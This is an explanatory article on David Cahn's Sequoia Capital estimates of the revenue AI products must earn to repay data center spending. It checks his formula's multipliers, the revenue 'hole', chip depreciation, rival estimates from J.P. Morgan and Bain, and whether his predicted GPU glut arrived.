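# David Cahn's "$200B question" and "$600B question": how much revenue must AI earn to repay its data centers?

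## How Cahn gets from Nvidia's sales to the revenue AI must earn

The "$200B question" is an estimate of how much customers must pay for artificial intelligence (AI) products for the companies building AI data centers to recover one year of spending. David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, published it in September 2023. He has raised the figure three times, to $600 billion in June 2024, $840 billion in June 2025 and $1.5 trillion in July 2026. To get the estimate, Cahn takes the yearly rate at which Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, sells to data centers. He doubles it to cover the cost of the rest of the data center, then doubles it again to leave a profit margin for the companies that sell AI products.

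Cahn was 27 when he left the investment firm Coatue for Sequoia in February 2023, according to Axios' *David Cahn leaves Coatue for Sequoia Capital* (2023). He was an early investor in AI. According to his Sequoia Capital profile, *David Cahn*, he led Coatue's investments in Runway, which makes AI video tools, and Hugging Face, a repository of open-source models, and has since backed several AI start-ups. Most companies of this kind rent computing power rather than sell it, so a glut of chips would lower their costs. Cahn has been open about this. In his first essay, he describes overbuilding as good in the long run and messy in the short run, and ends by inviting founders to write to him.

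### Who pays whom

Nvidia's results in the summer of 2023 prompted the question. The company forecast a jump in sales and then beat its forecast. Cahn wrote in *AI's $200B Question* that founders and investors took this as evidence that AI can generate billions of dollars of new revenue. But Nvidia's sales are a cost to its customers. A cloud company that has just bought a billion dollars' worth of chips has earned nothing from them yet, and what it eventually earns depends on who rents them and what for. Cahn expressed this by asking who "the customer's customer" is.

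AI revenue starts with customers, such as a person who subscribes to ChatGPT or a business that pays for a coding assistant like GitHub Copilot. The company selling the product usually rents computing time from a cloud provider such as Microsoft's Azure, Amazon's AWS or Google Cloud. The cloud provider charges by the hour for GPUs, the chips that do most of the computation in training and running AI models. It buys the GPUs, mostly from Nvidia, and also pays for the building, the power supply and the backup generators. Some firms do several of these things. Google, for example, sells AI products, rents out computing time and designs its own chips.

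Cahn counts only end-customer revenue, which is the money final users pay. When OpenAI pays Microsoft for computing and Microsoft pays Nvidia for chips, both payments may come from the same subscriber's money, so adding up the payments could count it more than once.

Investors' money can also pay for chips, so chip sales can exceed what end customers' spending would support. Cahn noted in 2023 that many AI companies were spending a large part of their venture capital on GPUs. The sums have grown a great deal since. Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told analysts in August 2026 that venture funding for AI had exceeded $400 billion in the first half of the year and that roughly 70% of such money goes on computing (Estrada, 2026, *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from…*). That works out to about $280 billion in six months. Kress presented this as evidence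 of strong demand, which it is, but in Cahn's terms it is also spending that end customers have yet to repay.

### The formula and its four versions

Written out, the calculation is:

**Required revenue = Nvidia's run-rate data center revenue × 2 × 2**

Run-rate revenue is revenue from a recent month or quarter scaled up to a full year, so a quarter with $10 billion of sales gives a run-rate of $40 billion. Cahn uses the rate he expects Nvidia to reach in the last quarter of the year. When sales are climbing, this rate is well above Nvidia's actual sales for the full year.

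Doubling GPU spending to estimate a data center's total cost assumes that GPUs make up half of it. In 2023 Cahn described the other half as energy, with about a dollar spent on running a GPU for every dollar spent on buying it. Sequoia Capital's *AI’s $600B Question*, his June 2024 update, also included buildings, backup generators and other items in that half. By 2026 he was calling the doubled figure total data center capital expenditure, or capex, meaning money spent on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. The multiplier stayed at 2 throughout, even though capex includes buildings but excludes electricity, which is a running cost.

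Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing a product. If a company's only direct cost is computing, at a price C, it needs revenue of C / (1 − m) to earn a gross margin of m. A 50% margin requires revenue of 2C, which is why Cahn doubles data center cost to get the required revenue. So each dollar spent on Nvidia's chips means two dollars of data center cost, which requires four dollars from end customers.

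The meaning of the 50% margin has also changed. In 2023 it belonged entirely to the business using the GPUs (Cahn's examples included Starbucks and Tesla as well as start-ups), and he warned that he had left out any margin for the cloud provider, which would raise the total. *AI's $1.5T Question* (Cahn, 2026) describes the same factor as a 50% margin "across the hyperscaler and the AI product company". Hyperscalers are the largest operators of data centers, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta. The later version is more lenient because two businesses share the margin that previously went to one. Critics have disputed both multipliers.

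The 2025 figure comes from one sentence in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams*, an essay mainly about competition for AI researchers. Cahn stated his input there, as he had in 2023. For 2024 and 2026, the text gives only the result. Dividing that result by four gives the input.

| Published | Nvidia's run-rate data center revenue | × 2 for the rest of the data center | × 2 for a 50% margin: required revenue |
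|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | $50 billion | $100 billion | $200 billion |
| June 2024 | $150 billion (implied) | $300 billion | $600 billion |
| June 2025 | $210 billion | $420 billion | $840 billion |
| July 2026 | about $375 billion (implied) | $750 billion | $1.5 trillion |

The multipliers never change, so all the growth in required revenue comes from the Nvidia sales column. The figures in that column are forecasts, and Nvidia's later results show how accurate they were.

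Cahn called the $50 billion in his 2023 version conservative, and it was. Nvidia earned $47.5 billion from data centers that fiscal year and sold about $19 billion of data center GPUs in the following quarter, a rate of $76 billion a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI industry needs to earn $600 billion per year to pay for…*. The $150 billion in the 2024 version therefore assumed that sales would roughly double again within months. Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%* reports data center revenue of $51.2 billion for the quarter to October 2025. Given that 66% growth, the annual run-rate a year earlier was about $123 billion, short of the $150 billion with one quarter of 2024 left. By October 2025 the run-rate was $205 billion, very close to the $210 billion Cahn had assumed for the end of that year.

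Cahn's input for 2026, an implied $375 billion, already looks low. Nvidia (2026) reported data center revenue of $89.0 billion for the quarter to July, an annual rate of $356 billion, which is slightly below his input. But revenue rose to $107.6 billion in the quarter to October, an annual rate of $430 billion. At that rate, his formula gives a required revenue of about $1.72 trillion.

Cahn has published neither that number nor the next one, which follows his method more closely because it uses a forecast for the final quarter. Nvidia expects total revenue of $130 billion, plus or minus 3%, for the quarter ending in January 2027, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026). Data centers brought in 93% of revenue in the previous quarter, so they would account for about $121 billion if that share holds. The quarter also has 14 weeks instead of the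 usual 13. Scaled to a 52-week year, $121 billion becomes roughly $449 billion, and the required revenue comes to about $1.8 trillion. Without the adjustment for the extra week, it would be $1.93 trillion. Nvidia's forecast assumes no sales of data center computing chips to China, so any such sales would raise the result. By Cahn's method, the required revenue has risen by about a fifth since July.

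### The "hole"

Cahn also asks how much of the required revenue the industry could plausibly earn. He calls the shortfall a "hole", meaning the required revenue minus the AI revenue he assumes or observes.

In 2023 he had very little to observe. The technology news site The Information had reported that OpenAI was generating $1 billion a year, and Microsoft had said it expected $10 billion from AI products such as its Copilot assistant. For everyone else Cahn filled in round numbers. He gave Google, Meta and Apple $10 billion each, and Oracle, ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent, X and Tesla $5 billion each. That makes:

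- OpenAI: $1 billion
- Microsoft, Google, Meta and Apple, at $10 billion each: $40 billion
- the six others, at $5 billion each: $30 billion

The total is $71 billion. Taking it from $200 billion leaves $129 billion, which Cahn rounded to a "$125B+ hole".

Of that $71 billion, $1 billion was reported revenue, $10 billion was a company's expectation, and the remaining $60 billion was what Cahn called "dummy assumptions". He meant them to be far too generous, so that the gap would remain after any reasonable objection to them. The list omits Amazon, which runs one of the largest clouds, though another $5 billion or $10 billion would barely have changed the total. In June 2025 Cahn conceded that his estimates of the big technology companies' AI revenue had probably been too high, which would make the gap larger.

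Cahn kept the same revenue placeholders in the 2024 version. Subtracting $71 billion in AI revenue from the required $600 billion leaves $529 billion. The Information had by then put OpenAI's revenue at $3.4 billion, and using that figure instead of the old $1 billion reduces the gap to about $527 billion. Cahn allowed for "a few more companies" and called the result a $500 billion hole, which leaves room for about five more firms with $5 billion each. The hole grew fourfold in nine months because he tripled the revenue requirement but kept his assumptions about income almost constant. He put no figure on the hole in 2025 or 2026.

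Cahn subtracts the $71 billion that the companies might earn in one year from the $200 billion that the GPUs must earn over their whole working life. This makes sense if capex stays level, though it has not. If it did, every year of building would add another $200 billion to what customers must eventually pay, and in the long run yearly revenue would have to keep up. Cahn's wording, that the hole needs filling "for each year of CapEx at today's levels", fits this reading.

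### A cross-check from the hyperscalers' budgets

In July 2026 Cahn added another way to calculate his total. He wrote that most forecasts put the hyperscalers' data center capex for 2026 at around $750 billion. That figure already covers buildings and power equipment as well as chips, so it only needs to be doubled for margin, which gives the same $1.5 trillion. He described the two methods as consistent over three years.

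The methods' results agree less closely than they seem to, because they cover different spending. Besides Nvidia-based AI, hyperscalers' budgets pay for ordinary servers and storage for cloud customers who run websites and databases, and for AI chips designed by other companies or by the hyperscalers themselves, such as Google's TPUs. A forecast that counts all of Amazon's capex also includes warehouses. Meanwhile, nearly half of Nvidia's sales go to customers whose spending isn't in those budgets. Kress listed them on the August call: governments building their own AI systems, ordinary businesses, and "neoclouds", which are smaller cloud companies, such as CoreWeave, that specialise in renting out GPUs.

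Of the $89.0 billion Nvidia was paid for the quarter to July 2026, $48.7 billion came from hyperscalers and $40.3 billion from everyone else, according to S&P Global (2026). That is about $195 billion and $161 billion a year. Doubling each, as Cahn does, gives a cost of about $390 billion for the hyperscalers' Nvidia-based data centers and $320 billion for everyone else's.

So the Nvidia method accounts for only a little over half of the $750 billion in hyperscaler capex. The other $360 billion or so has gone to something else, or to data centers in which chips make up less than half the cost. The capex method leaves out the $320 billion that other buyers are spending. The totals match because these two omissions happen to be similar in size, so the methods only weakly confirm each other. If anything, the omissions suggest that $1.5 trillion is too low for the whole industry, unless a large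 part of the hyperscalers' capex has nothing to do with AI. The exact amounts are unreliable, because they come from comparing one quarter's sales with a full year's budget and because hyperscalers rent some of their capacity from neoclouds.

Cahn expects the Nvidia method to fall further behind. It undercounts TPUs and other custom chips, and it assumes that a dollar of GPUs still needs only a dollar of everything else, although memory prices have soared and construction costs have risen. The capex method also misses a growing share of spending, because it leaves out customers other than hyperscalers. Nvidia's sales to those customers rose 138% over the year to July 2026, compared with 102% for hyperscalers, according to S&P Global.

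### What the figure measures

Cahn's $1.5 trillion is the total revenue needed from end customers to cover one year of capex. That revenue can arrive over as many years as the equipment stays in use, though the figure is easy to mistake for annual revenue.

Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, reported in a 2024 headline that the AI industry had to earn $600 billion per year, and attributed this to Cahn. But his figure is the revenue needed over the equipment's lifetime. If the equipment lasted five years, that would be $120 billion a year. The mistake is understandable, because Cahn used the word "lifetime" in 2023 and 2026 but not in his June 2024 essay, where he also subtracted a single year's revenue from the total. The yearly figure would be right only if companies kept spending at the same rate until all the equipment had been replaced.

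TechCrunch made a different mistake in July 2026, when it treated the $1.5 trillion as infrastructure spending. In Cahn's calculation, that spending is $750 billion, and the $1.5 trillion is what customers would have to pay in return.

The same essay gives a larger figure for required revenue, roughly $3 trillion. Cahn gets it by adding up his four versions ($200 billion, $600 billion, $840 billion and $1.5 trillion make $3.14 trillion). It is the total that customers must eventually pay for the data centers built since the launch of ChatGPT. On Cahn's assumptions, cumulative infrastructure spending over that period is about $1.57 trillion, which is easy to confuse with the $1.5 trillion of required revenue in the fourth version.

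Cahn cautions that the $3 trillion is not an exact total, because it adds up year-end run-rates, which are higher than Nvidia's actual sales over each twelve months. In the nine months to October 2026, for example, Nvidia's data center sales were about $272 billion, or $363 billion annualized, while the run-rate in the last quarter of that period was $430 billion. This matters less for a single version, which Cahn means to describe a year of building at the latest pace. But adding the run-rates together overstates how much equipment the industry has bought so far, and therefore how much revenue it needs to pay for that equipment.

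## Do the two doublings hold, and what do they imply per year?

A 10% change in either of Cahn's multipliers moves the required revenue for 2026 by $150 billion. Critics said the first multiplier overstates the cost of electricity, and they are partly right.

### From chips to data centers

Guido Appenzeller, an investor at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, objected to the 2023 version, in which energy alone accounted for the first doubling. Ben's Bites' *a16z investor* reports his estimate that each dollar of hardware uses about $0.15 of electricity over five years. Adding only that electricity to $50 billion of chips brings the cost to $57.5 billion. With a 50% margin, the required revenue is $115 billion instead of $200 billion.

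Later estimates support him on electricity. The research group Epoch AI modelled a US data center with one gigawatt (GW) of computing equipment, paying 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour and running at 71% of capacity on average. The electricity would then cost roughly $0.6 billion a year, or $3 billion over five years. Epoch AI puts the computing hardware for a gigawatt at $30 billion in its database of large AI data centers, so five years of electricity adds about 10 cents per dollar of hardware.

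The brokerage Bernstein estimates a higher power bill of $1.3 billion a year for a gigawatt site, at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, according to Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Over five years, that comes to just under 50 cents per dollar of GPUs, still less than half of what Cahn assumed.

Cahn responded in a footnote to his June 2024 essay for Sequoia Capital. He wrote that he had "summarized" the other costs as energy, and that Nvidia's October 2023 presentation to analysts also put GPUs at half the cost. By then he was calling the doubled figure the total cost of ownership, the cost of buying and running a data center. His reply defends the total but not the claim that the other half is energy. Buildings, generators, cooling and networking could account for much of that half, in which case $115 billion is much too low.

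More recent breakdowns suggest that they do. Bernstein estimated capex of $35 billion per gigawatt, with 39% going to GPUs, 13% to networking, 3% to ordinary processors (CPUs) and close to a third to mechanical and electrical equipment. Based on the GPU share alone, the multiplier should be about 2.6. But Nvidia's data center revenue also includes networking gear and CPUs. If Nvidia supplied everything in those categories, its share would be 55% and the multiplier 1.8. With Cahn's implied 2026 input of $375 billion, that range gives a required revenue of $1.4 trillion to $1.9 trillion.

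Other estimates fall on both sides of 2. In *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, the podcaster Dwarkesh put chips at 60–70% of capex, which implies a multiplier of 1.4 to 1.7. In a reply posted under marketstack's *The impossible maths of the impossible maths*, a writer who covered AI spending in a Financial Times article put GPUs at about 40%, which implies 2.5. Some of the spread probably comes from what each writer counts as a chip, since GPUs arrive at the data center in servers with many other parts. So 2 is a reasonable round number, but a weak basis for any figure more precise than "between one and two trillion".

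The running costs that the 2026 version leaves out are fairly small. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical gigawatt site requires $38 billion in up-front capex and $0.9 billion a year in operating expenses, so running costs add about 12% over five years. On $750 billion of capex, they would add nearly $90 billion. After the doubling for margin, the required revenue would rise from $1.5 trillion to about $1.68 trillion.

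Cahn warns that rising memory prices will make the formula's result too low, but how much too low depends on where the memory sits. GPUs contain their own high-bandwidth memory, and Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% to 63% of the component cost of AI chips between early 2024 and late 2025. If Nvidia passes that cost on, its revenue rises, and so does the formula's result. The formula leaves out the memory that data center owners buy separately for the rest of the server and for storage. *This Obviously is an AI Bubble. The Math Says So* (Anomaly Investments, 2026) reports that Microsoft attributed about $25 billion of its $190 billion budget for 2026 to higher component prices, especially for memory.

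The formula also misses custom chips, which is a bigger problem because no multiplier can correct for it. Data centers that use these chips are still expensive, because Bernstein found that racks built around them save only about 19% of total capex.

### Whose margin?

The choice of a 50% margin for the second doubling matters more than the dispute over electricity, as these results show:

| Gross margin | Left for data centers from each dollar of revenue | Required revenue on $50B of chips ($100B data center cost) | Required revenue on 2026 capex ($750B) |
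|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $0.70 | $143B | $1.07T |
| 50% | $0.50 | $200B | $1.5T |
| 70% | $0.30 | $333B | $2.5T |

Higher margins raise the required revenue because the data center costs the same whatever margin the sellers want. If they keep 70 cents of each dollar, only 30 cents goes toward that cost, so customers have to spend more in total to cover it. Competition that pushed margins down would lower the required revenue, but it would also leave the companies less to pay for staff, research and marketing.

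In the 2026 version, the hyperscaler and the product company share the 50%. Suppose the hyperscaler earns a margin a on what it charges for computing, and the product company earns a margin b on what it charges customers. The required revenue on a data center cost of C is then:

**C / ((1 − a) × (1 − b))**

The result equals Cahn's 2C if, for example, the two companies each earn a margin of about 29%. If the product company kept the 50% margin of the earlier versions and the hyperscaler earned 30%, the requirement for 2026 would be $2.14 trillion. If both earned 50%, it would be $3 trillion.

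Dwarkesh wrote that if America's AI capex is $400 billion a year, the data centers need to generate $400 billion in revenue over their lifetime for AI not to be a bubble in the short term. Cahn's method gives $800 billion for the same capex. Dwarkesh's figure is a floor, because it would repay the construction bill but leave nothing for electricity or for anyone's profit.

AI companies' reported gross margins don't determine which row of the table to use, because developers usually treat the computing that trains new models as research spending, which gross margin excludes. Cahn's formula counts every GPU, including those used for training. A company could therefore report a gross margin of 70% and still spend most of its revenue on computing.

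### From a lifetime total to an annual requirement

If the equipment lasts five years and earns the same amount in each of them, the $1.5 trillion for 2026 becomes an annual requirement of $300 billion. The equipment from earlier years still has to earn its share as well:

- 2023 version: $40 billion a year
- 2024 version: $120 billion a year
- 2025 version: $168 billion a year
- 2026 version: $300 billion a year

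Together they require about $628 billion a year, or somewhat less on Nvidia's actual sales.

The annual requirement would keep rising even if capex stayed at the 2026 level. In 2027 it would grow by $300 billion, to $928 billion. From 2028 companies would start retiring the oldest equipment, but because that equipment cost so much less than its replacements, the requirement would still climb to $1.19 trillion in 2028 and $1.37 trillion in 2029. By 2030 all the equipment in use would have been bought at the 2026 level of spending, and the requirement would reach $1.5 trillion.

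None of these numbers includes a return for whoever put up the money. Repaying $750 billion in five equal instalments takes $150 billion a year, and an investor who gets back exactly what they put in, years later, has made a poor investment. The level yearly payment that repays a sum and also earns a return r on the unpaid balance over n years is:

**Annual payment = capex × r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)**

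A 10% return over five years requires an annual payment of about $198 billion. Doubling that for margin brings the required annual revenue to about $396 billion, up from $300 billion.

That last step may count the hyperscaler's return twice, because the 50% margin now includes a share for the hyperscaler, which would provide that return. At $300 billion of revenue a year, $198 billion would repay the builders with their 10% return, leaving $102 billion, about a third of revenue, to cover running costs and everything the product companies need. So $300 billion could include a decent return for the hyperscaler at the product companies' expense, while $396 billion keeps the full 50% margin on top of that return.

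### How long do the chips last?

The five-year life is also an assumption, and investors have been arguing about it since 2025 because it affects annual depreciation, the loss in an asset's value that companies spread in their accounts over the years they expect to use it. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) gives the example of a $40,000 chip, which adds $10,000 a year to reported expenses over a four-year life but $5,000 a year over an eight-year life. Assuming the longer life raises reported profits without any change in the underlying business.

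The large companies have mostly moved toward longer assumed lives for their servers. Alphabet and Microsoft used four years until 2022 and six from 2023, according to theCUBE Research. Both still used six in June 2026, according to 李's *AI支出热潮是否正在埋下“贬值定时炸弹”？* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Meta lengthened the assumed life of most of its servers to 5.5 years, which added $1.96 billion to its net income in the first nine months of 2025, according to filings collected by Hudson Labs.

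Amazon did the opposite in the same year. From January 2025, it shortened the useful life of some servers and networking equipment from six years to five, citing the faster pace of technology development in a filing quoted in *Amazon's AI Reality Check* (Clapham, 2025). *AI Capex Arms Race* (Dubach, 2026) reports that Amazon expected the change to reduce its 2025 operating income by $700 million, on top of a $920 million charge for retiring equipment early. It is hard to believe that servers were aging faster at Amazon and more slowly at Meta, though the two companies may use them differently.

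Michael Burry, the investor who bet against the US housing market before the 2008 crash, thinks the largest technology companies depreciate their hardware over too many years. He estimates that they will understate depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, disagreed in November 2026, saying software can keep old hardware productive for longer.

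The chips themselves are durable. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) notes that Google rented out Nvidia's P100 until nine years after its launch, and that Microsoft retired the V100 after eight. Neither company stopped offering them because of chip failure. At NCSA, a US supercomputing center, staff replaced a total of six cards among 448 A100s monitored for 895 days and 608 H100s monitored for 146 days, a replacement rate below 1% a year for each model.

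But a working chip can still be a bad investment. Fortune (2026) explained in April that an asset's economic life ends when its revenue no longer covers the cost of buying, running and financing it. The Financial Times writer who replied to marketstack gives GPUs only about three years by this measure, because Nvidia releases a new generation every 18 to 24 months. He gives racks, memory and cabling five years. Cahn also argued in 2024 that old chips would lose value quickly. Rajgopal argues that even if old chips still run, that doesn't prove the accounting is right or that the investment earns enough.

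The dispute over how long the hardware lasts affects the annual requirement less than the amount of argument suggests. The Financial Times writer splits the cost into 40% for GPUs, 40% for racks and related hardware, and 20% for the building and cooling. If the building and cooling last 15 years, his hardware lifespans imply an annual requirement of about $340 billion on $750 billion of capex, including the 50% margin. If all the hardware lasts six years, close to what Alphabet and Microsoft assume, the requirement falls to about $220 billion. The simple five-year figure of $300 billion is between the two.

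If companies keep spending the same amount every year, the assumed life of the equipment eventually stops affecting the total revenue required each year. If equipment lasts three years, each year's purchases must earn $500 billion a year, and three years' purchases are in use at once. If it lasts six years, each year's purchases must earn $250 billion a year, and six years' purchases are in use. Both come to $1.5 trillion a year. With shorter lives, companies must reach that total sooner and have less computing capacity for the same money.

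The assumption that revenue is spread evenly over the years may be the weaker one. Zeoli argues that a GPU earns most of its money early, which company depreciation schedules don't reflect. Suppose, as an illustration, that revenue from the 2026 equipment fell by 30% each year. To reach $1.5 trillion in five years, the equipment would have to earn about $541 billion in the first year and $130 billion in the last, so a slow start would be very hard to make up.

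### J.P. Morgan's and Bain's estimates

J.P. Morgan and the consulting firm Bain have each asked a version of Cahn's question and published an annual figure. Their results look comparable with his until one checks how much spending each of them covers. The annual figures for Cahn are conversions of his totals, at five-year lives:

| Estimate | Spending covered | Annual revenue needed |
|---|---|---|
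| Cahn, 2026 version | $750B, one year | $300B |
| Cahn, all four versions | $1.57T in total | $628B |
| Cahn, capex held at the 2026 level | $750B every year | $1.5T |
| J.P. Morgan, with a 10% return | about $5T through 2030 | $650B |
| Bain | $500B every year | $2T |

J.P. Morgan Asset Management wrote in January 2026 that a 10% return on current AI investments could require $650 billion of annual revenue, or $35 a month from every iPhone user. The figure comes from a November 2025 report by the bank's research arm. 3DTested reproduces a passage from that report, which describes investments modelled "through 2030" and revenue continuing "into perpetuity". So the $650 billion a year would have to pay for far more than the data centers already built.

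J.P. Morgan's $650 billion is therefore close to Cahn's $628 billion only by coincidence, since it is meant to pay for about three times as much spending. A 10% return on $5 trillion is $500 billion a year. That leaves $150 billion for running costs and replacing worn-out equipment, but replacing $5 trillion of equipment every five years would cost $1 trillion a year. Either the bank's model assumes the equipment lasts much longer, or its "revenue" is closer to profit. Cahn's method would require about $2 trillion a year on the same spending. Fortune (2026) reported that J.P. Morgan raised its spending estimate from $5.1 trillion to $5.5 trillion in June 2026. If the required revenue rose in proportion, the $650 billion would become roughly $700 billion.

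Bain's *How Can We Meet AI’s Insatiable Demand for Compute Power?* (2025) estimated that meeting demand for computing by 2030 would take about $500 billion of capex a year. Based on how much capex cloud providers can sustain relative to their revenue, it concluded that $500 billion corresponds to $2 trillion of revenue a year, or four dollars of revenue for each dollar of capex. Cahn's method requires two dollars when spending is level, which would be $1 trillion a year for the same data centers.

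The difference is plausible because a cloud provider's revenue also pays for electricity, engineers, software and taxes. Bain's ratio reflects all of these, while Cahn's calculation has to fit them into his 50% margin. But Bain's ratio may be too strict for AI if a business that mostly rents out expensive chips can sustain higher capex relative to sales than an ordinary cloud business.

Bain also asked where the $2 trillion might come from. It estimated that revenue would still fall $800 billion a year short even if companies moved all their on-premises computing to the cloud and reinvested the savings from using AI in sales, marketing, customer support and research, about 20% of those budgets. Cahn has since put hyperscalers' 2026 spending at $750 billion, which is already 50% more than Bain's yearly spending figure. At Bain's ratio of revenue to spending, that would require $3 trillion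 of revenue a year.

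## Is a revenue gap the right test, and did Cahn's forecasts come true?

Appenzeller, who disputed Cahn's electricity costs in 2023, also argued more broadly that Cahn was looking for AI revenue in the wrong place. In the thread that Ben's Bites summarized, he pointed out that companies spend more than $200 billion a year on networking equipment. Cahn's multiplier of four would require $800 billion of "networking software" revenue, which nobody earns. Google uses its networks to sell advertising, so the return on them shows up as advertising sales. Appenzeller expected AI to become part of almost all software in the same way, so the cost of $50 billion of GPUs could be spread over about $5 trillion of annual IT spending.

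He is right that revenue doesn't have to be labeled as AI revenue to count. If better models lead people to click on more of Google's ads, that money can pay for GPUs just as subscription revenue can. Cahn's 2023 placeholder for Google covered AI products such as the chatbot Bard and left out any gain in advertising. But companies that buy networking equipment still have to earn the money to pay for it, and the comparison doesn't show that GPU buyers are earning that money.

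Only the money AI adds counts toward repaying a data center. Suppose a company would sell $100 billion of ads without AI and sells $108 billion with it. Then $8 billion counts, even if AI now helps choose every ad. If the company took $3 billion of that from a competitor that also owns data centers, the industry as a whole gained $5 billion.

Savings can also help repay a data center. A company that saves money by using its own GPUs can put each dollar saved toward the data center, whereas Cahn's formula puts only half of each dollar of revenue toward it. Customers' savings don't count in the same way, because if a law firm saves $1 million with a $50,000 AI subscription, the AI industry receives only the $50,000.

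The comparison with IT budgets no longer makes the spending look small. In 2023, GPU spending was 1% of the $5 trillion in IT budgets. The Nvidia sales that Cahn's figures imply for 2026 are 7.5% of that same total, and the annual revenue required for all four years of building, about $628 billion, is more than 12%. IT budgets have presumably grown since 2023, but covering that much would still require far larger budgets or deep cuts to other spending.

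### Railroads and dark fiber

Another common rebuttal was that capital spending on GPUs is like building railroads, where the trains and destinations come after the track. Cahn agreed in his June 2024 essay for Sequoia Capital, but gave three reasons the builders could still lose money.

One was pricing power. Only so many tracks fit between San Francisco and Los Angeles, so their owners can charge a good price. GPU computing was becoming a commodity sold by the hour, and new specialist clouds kept entering the market. When fixed costs are high and one more hour of computing, like one more airline seat, costs little to supply, competition tends to push the price down toward that small cost. A GPU owner would then recover the electricity bill but not the price of the chip. This argument depends on spare capacity, though, because owners can charge more when GPUs are scarce, as airlines do for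 the last seats on a nearly full plane.

Cahn also noted that railroad investors lost a great deal of money even though railroads changed the economy. He thought it was easier to pick the losers in such a boom than the winners, and gave canals as the losers in the case of railroads.

His third reason was that chips improve much faster than railroad track. Nvidia had announced the B100, with 2.5 times the performance of the H100 at a 25% higher price, or twice the performance per dollar. Cahn concluded that investors were overestimating what an H100 would be worth in three or four years.

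He was right about the improvement, which was even larger than that. *AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026), from the chip and data center research firm SemiAnalysis, found that the best setup of Nvidia's newer GB300 processes about 17 times as many tokens per GPU as the best H100 setup. Tokens are the small units of text by which AI companies meter use. The newer GPU costs about 70% more to own and run, so each token costs roughly a tenth as much. By Cahn's reasoning, H100 rents should have collapsed, but they rose in 2026 because customers couldn't get enough newer chips.

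Investors at Andreessen Horowitz contrast GPUs with the fiber-optic cable that telecom companies laid in the late 1990s, much of which stayed unused, or "dark". Martin Casado, a partner there, said that customers now buy nearly every GPU before it is made, and that supply was booked into 2028, according to 董, in *顶尖风投a16z：顶尖人才涌向AI基建，基础设施设计将“推倒重来*. His colleague Ben Horowitz added that in 1999 few people were online to use the extra bandwidth. The contrast is fair, but an advance order only proves that the GPU has a buyer. Cahn asks who pays the buyer, and some of that money comes from venture capital.

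Both firms have money at stake. Casado and Horowitz were promoting the Machine Age Fund, a new fund for AI infrastructure, which gave them a reason to describe computing as scarce. Sequoia backs startups that would benefit from a glut of computing, and Cahn wrote in 2023 that the firm wanted to invest in startups that could fill the revenue gap.

### Why hyperscalers build ahead of revenue

In *The Game Theory of AI CapEx* (Sequoia Capital, 2024), Cahn imagines a company that has no competitors and knows AI will matter as much as the internet. He thinks it would build slowly, waiting for some revenue, seeing how liquid cooling performs and changing its designs as chips change. So he treats the argument over capex as one about how fast to build. He adds that people who expect rapid progress in AI should worry more about building too early, because the data centers will be outdated sooner.

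Real companies hurry because they have rivals. Amazon, Microsoft and Google were defending their shares of a cloud market that Cahn put at $250 billion a year. Land, power and construction workers were scarce, so a company that waited risked losing them to someone else.

Cahn gives no figures for this, so the ones here are made up. Two cloud companies can each build a data center that will lose $20 billion. If only one builds, the builder also takes $40 billion of profit from the other.

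- If the rival builds, a company loses $20 billion by building and $40 billion by waiting.
- If the rival waits, a company gains $20 billion by building and nothing by waiting.

Building is the better choice in both cases, so both build, and both end up $20 billion worse off than if both had waited. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

If hyperscalers are in this position, a revenue gap can last for years even if every company acts rationally, so it is a poor predictor of when spending will stop. It is more useful for estimating what the builders could lose as a group, because the $40 billion each company is protecting adds nothing to the industry's total income.

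Cahn expected those losses to fall on the owners of infrastructure. In Sequoia Capital's *Steel, Servers and Power*, he described how the risk reaches them. A property developer leases a data center to a technology company for 15 or 20 years and borrows against the lease. The lenders rely on the credit of Microsoft or Amazon rather than on AI demand, and a hyperscaler would have to keep paying rent on a data center it no longer needed. Smaller cloud companies have weaker credit. Nvidia has taken on some of their risk by promising up to $118 billion in guarantees for its cloud customers, according to 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026).

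In this account, startups get a subsidy. They did get cheaper AI in 2026, but not because of a GPU surplus. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reported for Axios that GPU rents rose over the year while token prices plunged. He attributed the plunge to cheaper open-source models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. So startups that buy tokens have gained, but those that rent GPUs to train their own models are paying more.

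### Did the glut arrive?

Cahn wrote in his July 2026 update that his arithmetic had been "consistent and predictive". His predictions of events are in the essays, not in the formula itself. In 2023, he forecast that the GPU shortage would give way to a glut.

The GPU shortage did ease by June 2024, when most people Cahn spoke to could get GPUs fairly easily, though he expected another squeeze when the B100 arrived. Rents reached a low in October 2025, but Nishball and colleagues reported on May 1, 2026 that the price of a one-year H100 contract had since risen 40%. In June, 中财网's *B200租金暴涨94% AI算力荒延续* (2026) gave the prices as $1.70 an hour before the rise and $2.35 after it. Cloud providers had sold out of on-demand capacity, and a buyer of 1,000 GPUs had to wait 12 to 15 months.

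TechCrunch seemed to contradict this in July, when it wrote that GPU prices were falling as the supply of computing broadened. The newsletter that summarized its article, in the same issue as Fernholz's *Can AI Answer the $3 Trillion Question?*, gave no prices or dates for the claim. The claim could refer to short-term rents, which fluctuate. H100 rents on Ornn, a trading platform for computing, ranged from the mid-$2s to over $3 within 30 days, according to *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). The claim could also refer to the long decline before October 2025, but it doesn't fit 2026 as a whole.

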